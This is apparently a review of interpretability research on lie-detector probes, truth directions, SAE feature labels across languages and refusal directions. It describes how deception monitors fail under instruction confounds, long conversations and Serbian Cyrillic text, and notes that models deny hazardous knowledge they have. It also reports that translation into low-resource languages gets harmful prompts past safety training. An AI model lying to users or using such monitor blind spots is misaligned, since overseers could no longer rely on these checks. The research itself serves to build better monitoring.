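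Something very similar happens with real lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing types of truth and lie probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But the two sets of answers also came with different instructions, which made them easier to tell apart.

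To remove the clue, the researchers placed both answers after the same character instructions. The score of one probe, which reads the model's activations after asking it whether it has just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. For example, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]". On this test, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, and the exception scored answers backwards in several other tests. The probes' directions apparently depended heavily on whether the model was following instructions.

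Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. They added questions where the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer was no longer always the instructed one. This probe reached 0.976 on the characters' answers with identical instructions, although its training data included no such characters. Its score was at least 0.900 in all three models they tested. These models therefore have a direction that works for both simple facts and role-play, which the earlier probes had not found.

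Breaking a probe's link with one misleading clue may still leave it reliant on others. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses a question about lying passed all three tests for known confounders almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the characters' answers was only 0.171.

### What a joint probe can and cannot show

A probe trained on every domain can also succeed even when each domain represents the feature in a different direction. Suppose true and false statements have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in domain A, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in domain B. A probe trained on A uses the direction (1, 0), which gives every statement in B a score of 0. A probe trained on both domains can use (1, 1), which classifies every statement correctly but is only the sum of the two domains' separate directions.

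This is relevant to the main result of Ying and colleagues, because they trained their joint probe on examples from every domain in which they tested it. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the plain sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each task's own probe. The example above would produce the same pattern.

Testing on a domain left out of training gives a clearer answer. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially. A network that could select among 16 small nonlinear probes did no better. Al Zami and colleagues had more success with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models told in several kinds of situation. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Training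 on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average AUROC on unseen datasets to 0.850.

The evidence for a shared direction is thus fairly good when a model outputs a false statement despite having learned the truth, but much weaker when the direction is meant to show whether an answer is correct.

It is also unclear what "truth" means for the joint probe. In the expectation-inverted data, a true statement counts as a lie, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 there. The joint probe does well on both this data and ordinary facts, so it cannot be tracking literal truth alone. It may be tracking whether a statement fits what the user expects, which is close to the instruction-following that von Klinski and colleagues tried to remove. They would label the same true statement honest, whatever role the model is playing. A lie detector cannot satisfy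 both definitions, and an operator cannot tell which one it uses from the label "truth" or "honesty" alone.

### Good for detection, poor for steering

If the general direction is a sum of separate detectors, steering with it may not make a model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,000 factual questions that each had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added truth directions to the model's computation at one layer and measured the change in

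log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which means the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7%. It made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may use only the domain-specific directions when it produces an answer. But these effects are small and come from one small model. The test also favoured directions from factual datasets, because every question was factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which could mean that the general direction steers badly because it includes sycophancy.

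### When transfer succeeds for the wrong reason

Good transfer does not prove shared meaning either. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on geography questions to distinguish honest answers from lies, and then did so perfectly for science and history. The test used the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B and 12 facts per subject. All the prompts for lies opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while all the honest prompts were short, direct questions. As *Rift* acknowledges, the probe could have learned to recognise the game. Testing it on new subjects would not reveal this, because the prompts kept the same format.

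Al Zami and colleagues ran a stricter check on lies about knowledge. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters who deny what they know and characters who admit it, and used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a lie direction. The direction's AUROC on this part of the benchmark was 0.919, which would normally suggest that it works in a new domain.

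At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the direction flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest statements of ignorance, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. When the researchers kept only replies with the exact wording "I do not know the answer", its AUROC dropped to 0.712, within the range for random directions (up to 0.733). A label such as "says it does not know" would fit the evidence better than "lies about what it knows".

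They then built a direction from two kinds of questions, those whose answers the model knows and those nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. The direction reached 0.793 on the identically worded replies. This suggests the activations contain some information about whether the model knows the answer. However, the honest and dishonest replies still followed different questions, and the method failed in Gemma 3 27B.

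Another of their probes, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, ranked the lies about hazardous knowledge with an AUROC of 0.936. But at the benchmark's threshold it caught none of the 139 lies, much as Gao's threshold failed on AgentDojo. A threshold can also fail when users' requests change after deployment or a long conversation changes course.

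## Can a direction change its meaning during a conversation?

A conversation can gradually move a model into an unfamiliar context within a single input. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning when this happens, mainly in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). After a few exchanges, the direction could rank false answers above true ones on the topic under discussion, though it still separated true from false answers about general facts.

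### Fitting a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions, then rewrite each one to reverse its correct answer. This kept the two answers balanced, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

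The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer, so they could see how the model represents even the answer it would not have given. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and kept the rest for testing. The probe's weights give the factuality direction.

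They summarise the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. Suppose there are two questions with these scores:

| | Factual answer | False answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Question 2, before the conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
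| Question 1, afterwards | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| Question 2, afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 8 to −3, although the direction still ranks the answers to question 2 correctly. A negative margin means that false answers score higher overall, but not necessarily on every question.

Like AUROC, the margin does not change when all answers shift by the same amount. In the conversation about consciousness described below, all answers did move somewhat towards the non-factual side.

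### Opposite day

The first test used a prompt of three exchanges. In the first, the user announces "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The other two are questions with false answers. Before this prompt, the direction cleanly separated true from false answers to the held-out questions. The announcement alone removed much of the separation, and adding the two examples reversed it, making the margin negative. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

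Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction tracked which answer the model treats as correct behaviour. Chat training rewards truthful answers, so that is normally the true answer. They therefore fitted a new direction on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by their actual truth. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar when they trained a lie detector on instructions to answer wrongly. Lampinen and colleagues used the new direction in their remaining factuality experiments.

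### Consciousness and chakras

One of the longer conversations was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. The other, written by a language model, begins with the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends with the model describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as though it had written the replies.

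In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed positive. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after opposite day | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
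| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The choice of layer may have improved the results on generic questions, because Lampinen and colleagues picked the layer where the probe did best on those questions, including after the conversations. But the difference between generic and topical questions also appeared at the other layers where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because scoring an answer about qualia as factual or false requires taking a position on a disputed subject.

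A direction refitted to withstand opposite day flipped in much the same way as the original. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels, was less reliable still. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

### What makes the scores flip?

The scores changed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, so the flip does not depend on replaying a conversation someone else wrote. They kept the user's messages as close to the original as they could.

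They also used a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. They then extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its own replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but did not become positive.

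Stories changed the scores for related questions much less than the conversations did. When the user asked for science fiction and the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores hardly changed. They changed more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. The fictional framing may not be the only cause of the difference, because the stories, unlike the conversations, had only one request and one reply.

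The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker flip, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The difference may be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make less use of a long context.

### The same push, opposite effects

For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction that predicted, at the token before the answer, whether the answer would be yes. With no conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

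So a developer who tested this intervention only in the consciousness conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe in long conversations. The experiment does not show what the factuality direction itself does to the model's output, because the two directions come from different tokens.

### Has the model's assessment changed?

The simplest explanation is that the conversation changed what the model internally assesses as true. Models' stated views do shift as text accumulates. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. The models' choices of software tools shifted in line with their stated beliefs. But a model consistently playing a role could produce both results.

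Some changes in a truth score are also appropriate. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a description of a picture, such as children playing in water, followed by a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. Truth probes' scores for the conclusion generally changed with the description, as they should. Moving the description's activations along the truth direction also changed the conclusion's score, so the direction seems to play some part in the inference. However, irrelevant text often changed the scores too.

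A direction like this may represent what is true given the preceding text. That could explain part of the chakras result. The scripted argument is harder to explain this way, because the model's assessment would have to reverse each time the other side spoke.

### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. It fits the swings during the argument, the partial recovery after the self-criticism and the weak effect of stories.

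*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, provides independent evidence that conversations of this kind move models out of their usual role. The team subtracted the average activation across many roles from that of the default assistant, and tracked three models' positions along the resulting direction. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. The latest user message predicted a reply's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), which fits the fast reversals in the argument. Lampinen and colleagues did not measure this direction, so it is unknown whether the factuality margin falls as a model drifts away from the assistant.

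Role-play does not always reverse truth scores, however. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Prompts and biographical examples raised the scores of the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones, but both groups still scored close to ordinary falsehoods.

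Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Training that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. If role-play explains the flips in Gemma, something about those conversations must make it more effective than telling a model to be Darwin. The reason may be that the model has already asserted the false claims over several turns. Differences between the models and probes could also matter. The position of the statements probably does not matter, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements from the user's message to the model's reply.

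### Did the direction ever stand for factuality?

Alternatively, the direction may only ever have tracked the answer the model treats as right in context. The first opposite-day result suggests this, as do the accuracy figures, since the margin became negative where Gemma's answers became mostly false and stayed positive where they remained mostly true. But after the self-criticism, the margin for generic questions fell even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The direction must therefore reflect more than which answer the model will give, perhaps including its confidence.

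The refitted direction rules out only a narrow version of this explanation. A probe trained to ignore an announcement about opposite day can still track what a spiritual teacher would say. As with truth probes in new domains, a better direction may exist even though this one failed.

There is some evidence that a direction can keep its meaning. The role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues included this same Gemma model, and their new probe still identified the factual answers. It did worst with a wizard from the Harry Potter books (an AUROC of 0.693), possibly because the model has read so much about that world that its facts are mixed up with real ones. But the tests used single questions and answers, and the researchers leave long conversations to future work.

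Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, also found that context can change a truth direction without erasing the difference between true and false statements. They compared truth directions derived with and without added context in four models. The direction changed more when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training, but context generally increased the distance between true and false statements.

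This explanation is compatible with role-play, because a role can determine which answer is appropriate and the direction can track that answer. Researchers can distinguish both from a changed assessment by testing whether the activations still contain the factual answer when the model gives a false one.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Such a test needs conversations in which the truth of a statement doesn't determine the role's answer. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) show why in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. They told models to judge statements incorrectly and trained probes to predict the resulting "True" or "False". The probes succeeded, but a model that obeys always outputs the reverse of the truth, so a probe that detects the truth would do as well as one that detects the planned output.

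Researchers could instead collect many conversations on each topic, some leading the model to true answers and others to false ones. They would train a probe on some of these conversations to identify which answers are actually true, then test it on topics and conversations left out of training. If it ranked true answers higher regardless of the role, the factual information would have survived, and Lampinen and colleagues' direction would have failed to isolate it. If many such attempts failed, it would become more likely that the model's assessment had changed, although the information might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect. An easy first step would be to run von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation.

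Behavioural tests would also help. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models' false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims. The misaligned Llama model defended its claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Models fine-tuned to play historical figures defended theirs 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. If Gemma readily withdrew its claims about chakras and reasoned from the real facts, that would be evidence that it was role-playing. Persistence would not show that Gemma believed the claims, because current measures cannot distinguish belief from role-played belief, as the LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues.

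### Why a check at release cannot find the problem

As with features after fine-tuning, whether a flipped score is an error depends on what the monitor is for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent for a detector to find. Not flagging the chakras conversation might therefore be correct for a monitor of deceptive intent, but it would be a failure for one meant to protect users from false claims.

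None of the explanations involves a change to the model's weights. The same model and monitor can rank answers correctly at the start of a conversation and in reverse a few exchanges later. Comparing the deployed model with the approved version would not reveal this reversal, and neither would repeating the release tests on short prompts. Adding general-knowledge questions to a live conversation could also miss it, because the direction still ranks the answers to those questions correctly.

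A new threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking. Flipping the sign of the score would not work either, because the monitor would then be wrong about general facts in the same conversation. The operator has to test the monitor inside conversations, on the subjects being discussed, with both true and false answers. Lampinen and colleagues warn that SAE features may also change their meaning over a conversation. They tested only trained directions, so how often labelled features do this has not yet been measured.

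## Do features and their labels hold in other languages?

A user who writes in another language can give a model text of a kind that nobody examined when labelling its features. Developers train many public SAEs, including those for Gemma 2, mainly on English, and the passages used to write labels often come from similar text. Whether a label still applies in Turkish or Serbian depends on whether the model uses the same features for the same content as it does in English. It largely does, especially in its middle layers, but the overlap is far from complete, and labels don't indicate which languages they cover.

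### The same concept in several languages

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness fired each time and activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so sharing seems to increase with model size.

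Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested many more languages, 23 in all. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and used sentences that linguists had annotated for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. For each property in each language, they trained a probe, estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's output, and listed the 32 most influential features. They then compared the lists for different languages using the Jaccard overlap (features in both lists divided by features in at least one), which Galichin and colleagues also used for base and chat models.

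The overlap reached 50% for some properties, or about 21 features in common between two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Some of the overlap comes from features that matter for grammar in general, since the sets for two different categories, such as masculine gender and singular number, overlapped by 13.9% on average.

Removing every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages cut the probes' performance in Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%. A small group of widely shared features therefore carries most of the information these probes use.

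Brinkmann and colleagues also amplified one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without affecting the other properties. Amplifying a feature did not always work, and they had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

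These SAEs may make the languages look more alike than they are. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so they probably contain few features specific to Turkish and have to represent Turkish sentences with features learned from English. Grammatical number is also an easier case than most labels because it occurs in nearly every sentence.

### Why middle layers share more than late ones

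In a common account of multilingual models, the early layers convert text into representations that depend less and less on the language, the middle layers work with these, and the late layers convert the result into words of a particular language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found this pattern in the features of Llama 3.2 1B. Features shared by 9 to 15 of the 15 languages they tested were mostly in early and middle layers. Features specific to one language, and those shared by two to eight, were mostly in middle and late layers.

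*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports representations shared across languages, in models trained on different mixtures of English and other languages. These formed even when neither English nor any other language dominated the training data. In the final layers, a small set of frequently active features determined the output language, and changing those features made the model respond in a different language.

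Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied whether a model determines the language or the content of its answer first. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the activation at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 could switch the output to English, and an activation from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The choice of sentence only began to matter at layer 17. On a reading test with four options, copying the activation from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. The choice between other languages came later, at about layer 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths, though the steps were less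 distinct in Llama.

How well a feature's label carries over to other languages should therefore depend on the feature's depth in the model. Features from the middle of the model are more likely than those near the output to respond to content in any language.

### Features for one language or one script

Several groups have looked for features that mark a language, among them Deng and colleagues in 2025. Andrylie and colleagues used a measure based on entropy. For each feature, they calculated the share of tokens on which it fires in each language, then divided these shares by their sum to get proportions p₁ to p₁₅. The entropy is

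H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

It is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and ln 15 ≈ 2.71 if it fires equally often in all 15. To count as specific to a language, a feature also had to fire on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and less than half as often in every other language.

Only 540 of about two million features met these conditions. The conditions exclude rare features, so the low count doesn't show that nearly all the others work in every language. A feature for a Thai legal term, for example, would fire on far fewer than 10% of Thai tokens, however closely it was tied to Thai.

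The automatic labels for these features can be misleading. Andrylie and colleagues give the labels of two English-specific features in the model's last layer. One describes conversational and narrative fragments with idioms and filler words, and the other describes structural elements of formal writing, such as numbers, dates and conjunctions. Neither mentions English, probably because the example passages were in English and the labelling model had nothing to contrast them with. A reader of the second label would expect the feature to fire just as readily on the dates in a Korean report, but it fires less than half as often in any other language as in English. These labels still did reasonably well in the usual grading, with a median accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

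A feature that seems to mark a language may instead mark its script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to find the features and neurons associated with each language. They then converted the same sentences into the Latin alphabet and repeated the search. For Hindi, Chinese and other languages not normally written in that alphabet, the new set usually had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3 with the original set and almost no overlap with the English set. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script.

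The low overlap persisted in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, which were much better at translating romanised text, so poor understanding of romanised text doesn't fully explain it. A feature labelled "Hindi" probably responds to Hindi in its usual script and may well not activate when someone types Hindi in Latin letters.

This is only weak evidence about features for content, however, because Verma and colleagues deliberately selected units that distinguish languages, and script is one of a language's most distinctive properties. Karne also objects that much romanised text is artificial. Conversion programs produce spellings that a model has rarely seen, so the experiment changes both the script and how natural the text is.

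### A language with two alphabets

Serbian avoids the second problem. People write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. The alphabet can therefore change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same, and both versions are ordinary text.

Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, about 100 each from news, children's educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. For every version, Karne added a rewording and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which made 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English rewordings and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English rewordings unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

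The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 that have 16,384 features per layer. Karne recorded which features fired on the last token of each text and calculated the Jaccard overlap between pairs of texts, averaged over all 62 layers:

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English rewording | 0.63 |
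| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian rewording | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average. If two texts activate 22 features each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, and 0.13 means they share about 5. Rewording a sentence within English lowered the overlap to 0.63, so 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 1 for judging how much of the feature set the Russian rewording kept. The overlap for shared meaning was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57, and declined towards the output, consistent with the work on other models. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with lower values.

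The overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts can be consistent with the results of Verma and colleagues, who counted only features that mark a language. Karne counted every feature that fired, and most of a sentence's features can survive a change of alphabet even if the ones that identify the language do not.

### Do the labels hold in Serbian?

Similar sets of features don't guarantee that any particular feature fires reliably. To test individual features, Karne paired features with sentences where they fired on both the English original and the Russian rewording. The two texts share only their meaning, so a feature that fires on both is a good candidate for tracking content. Karne took the features' labels from Neuronpedia and kept only features whose labels a language model judged to describe content rather than spelling, formatting or a language. This left 287 to 796 features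 and 1,072 to 2,236 pairs at each of four layers.

The miss rate is the share of these pairs in which the feature stays silent on another version of the sentence:

| Layer | English rewording | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

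At layer 53, the features missed Serbian, averaged over its two scripts, about four times as often as reworded English and about twice as often as Russian. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

Someone testing only in English would probably pick the wrong layer for a monitor. Of the four layers, layer 53 missed the fewest English rewordings but the most Serbian sentences in each script. Layer 31 did only slightly worse in English and missed about a third fewer Cyrillic sentences.

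The comparison between the two scripts gives the cleanest result, because the sentences differ only in alphabet. The miss rates were nearly the same at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The Cyrillic rate was also higher in every subject category and with labels from a second language model.

Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms the model saw most often in training. In recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, English makes up 40 to 45% of pages, Russian 6 to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of written Serbian is in the Latin alphabet. The miss rates follow this order, but three languages are too few to establish the cause. A shortage of Cyrillic text could affect the model, the SAE or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

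Tokenisation is another possible cause, since the same Serbian text takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts. But that check used the overlap of whole feature sets, so it is less informative about individual features in late layers.

The average Serbian miss rate was lower in larger models. It was 53.8% in Gemma 3 1B, 32.6% in the 12B version and 26.3% in the 27B version, using labels from the same language model and the deepest layer tested in each. This fits Anthropic's finding that larger models share more features between languages. English miss rates were between 5.9% and 10.0% in all three, so an English test would not have revealed the difference.

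### How much of the gap comes from selecting the features?

Choosing features that fire in English and Russian gives those languages an advantage. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a feature responds to a given sentence in any one language, independently of the others, and that where it responds, it fires on 95% of wordings. The feature is equally reliable in all three languages. If researchers keep only the cases in which it fired in English and Russian, it must respond to those sentences in both languages, so it misses just 5% of further English or Russian wordings. In Serbian, it still misses

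1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%

The Serbian miss rate is almost five times as high, even though the feature is no worse at Serbian. Karne acknowledges this and treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Repeating the selection with English and Serbian, then testing on Russian, would show how much of the gap remains. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts isn't affected, because Karne used neither script to choose the features.

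Some of the missed sentences don't contain the concept in the feature's label. Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept it named was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" missed a Cyrillic sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of some prisoners. The feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason that the label didn't capture. In such cases the label was already incomplete in English, which is a different problem from a feature that stops responding in Serbian. Karne judged the cases alone and knew the layer and script of each, so the percentages are rough.

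They also can't be used to correct the miss rates. That would require removing both the misses and the successes in which the concept was absent, and nobody has counted those successes. Karne also found similar gaps between the scripts without filtering the features by label. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how consistently features fire across languages than of how accurate their labels are.

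Another limitation is that the label test used only the last token. A feature labeled "mice" might fire on the Serbian word for mice in the middle of a sentence but not at the end, which the test would count as a miss. A monitor that reads every token would still catch it. Karne compared different ways of combining tokens, but only for the overlap results.

When a feature fails to fire, the model may still represent the content through a more general feature, a possibility that Karne leaves for future work. If "athletes" fires where "Olympic athletes" did before, a monitor that uses "Olympic athletes" still works only if it also includes "athletes".

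### Correct language labels without the expected effect

Labels that correctly name a language can also fail to predict how a feature affects the output. Qian and Scherrer selected three to seven features per layer and checked by hand that each was related to the relevant languages. They removed the features for the original language, added those for English, or did both. The share of outputs in English stayed between 0% and 5%, the same range as without any change. Copying whole activations at the same layer produced English in 76% to 97% of outputs.

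Andrylie and colleagues did shift the output towards a chosen language with SAE features, but they amplified many features in several layers at every token. Qian and Scherrer changed only one layer at the last token of the prompt, so they may have used too few features or intervened in the wrong place. A different dictionary might also contain better features. The SAEs for Qian and Scherrer's other two models reconstructed the activations too poorly to settle the question.

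### Toxicity classifiers trained on English

For a monitor, the practical question is whether features chosen in one language can detect the same kind of text in another. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested this with toxic comments. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, added up each SAE feature's values over all the tokens, and recorded whether the total exceeded 1. A linear classifier then learned from these yes-or-no values which texts were toxic. They trained one classifier on English and others on each of the remaining languages, and reported the F1 score:

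F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags.

| Test language | F1, trained in that language | F1, trained in English | Overlap of the top 20 features with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
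| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

The classifiers trained in the target language did better in every case. Using the English classifier instead lowered performance by between 0.085 (Russian) and 0.264 (Chinese). The chat version of the model gave similar results, with slightly better transfer.

The last column compares the 20 most important features of the English classifier with those of the classifier for the target language. An overlap of 0.237 corresponds to about eight shared features out of 20, and 0.061 to about two. In both versions of the model, transfer was better for languages with higher overlap, although four languages are too few to establish a rule. The English classifier did well in Russian even though most of its top features differed from those of the Russian classifier, probably because it could also use thousands of other features. A monitor that used only the best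 few English features would have fewer others to rely on if some did not transfer.

Gallifant and colleagues also tested the toxicity features on versions of the texts that they had translated into English, and the scores were almost the same as for the originals: 0.886 for Russian, 0.771 for Spanish, 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese. This suggests that the lower scores, such as those for Chinese, are not mainly due to features failing to fire in the original language, since translation should then have helped.

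The result may instead come from differences between the datasets. Annotators in each language labeled different comments and may have drawn the line between rude and toxic differently, and a classifier trained in the target language learns its annotators' standard. Translation can also soften or lose an insult, which could hide a real benefit from using English. Testing the classifier on the same comments in every language, with the same toxicity labels and checks by native speakers, would distinguish between these explanations.

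## Do harmfulness and refusal directions work in low-resource languages?

Chat models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training text. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts translated into such languages bypassed GPT-4's safety training up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

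A monitor that reads the model's activations could catch some of these requests, but only if the direction it uses still works in languages where the model fails to refuse. Karne's features missed more sentences in Serbian than in English, and many of the languages discussed below have a smaller share of the web than Serbian.

### Do languages share a refusal direction?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared refusal directions in 14 languages. (This is not the OpenAI team that studied toxic personas.) They translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate to make the PolyRefuse dataset. They computed refusal directions by subtracting averages, as in the work on base and chat models.

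Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, a language with about 47 million speakers. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also did far worse in Yoruba than in any other language. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

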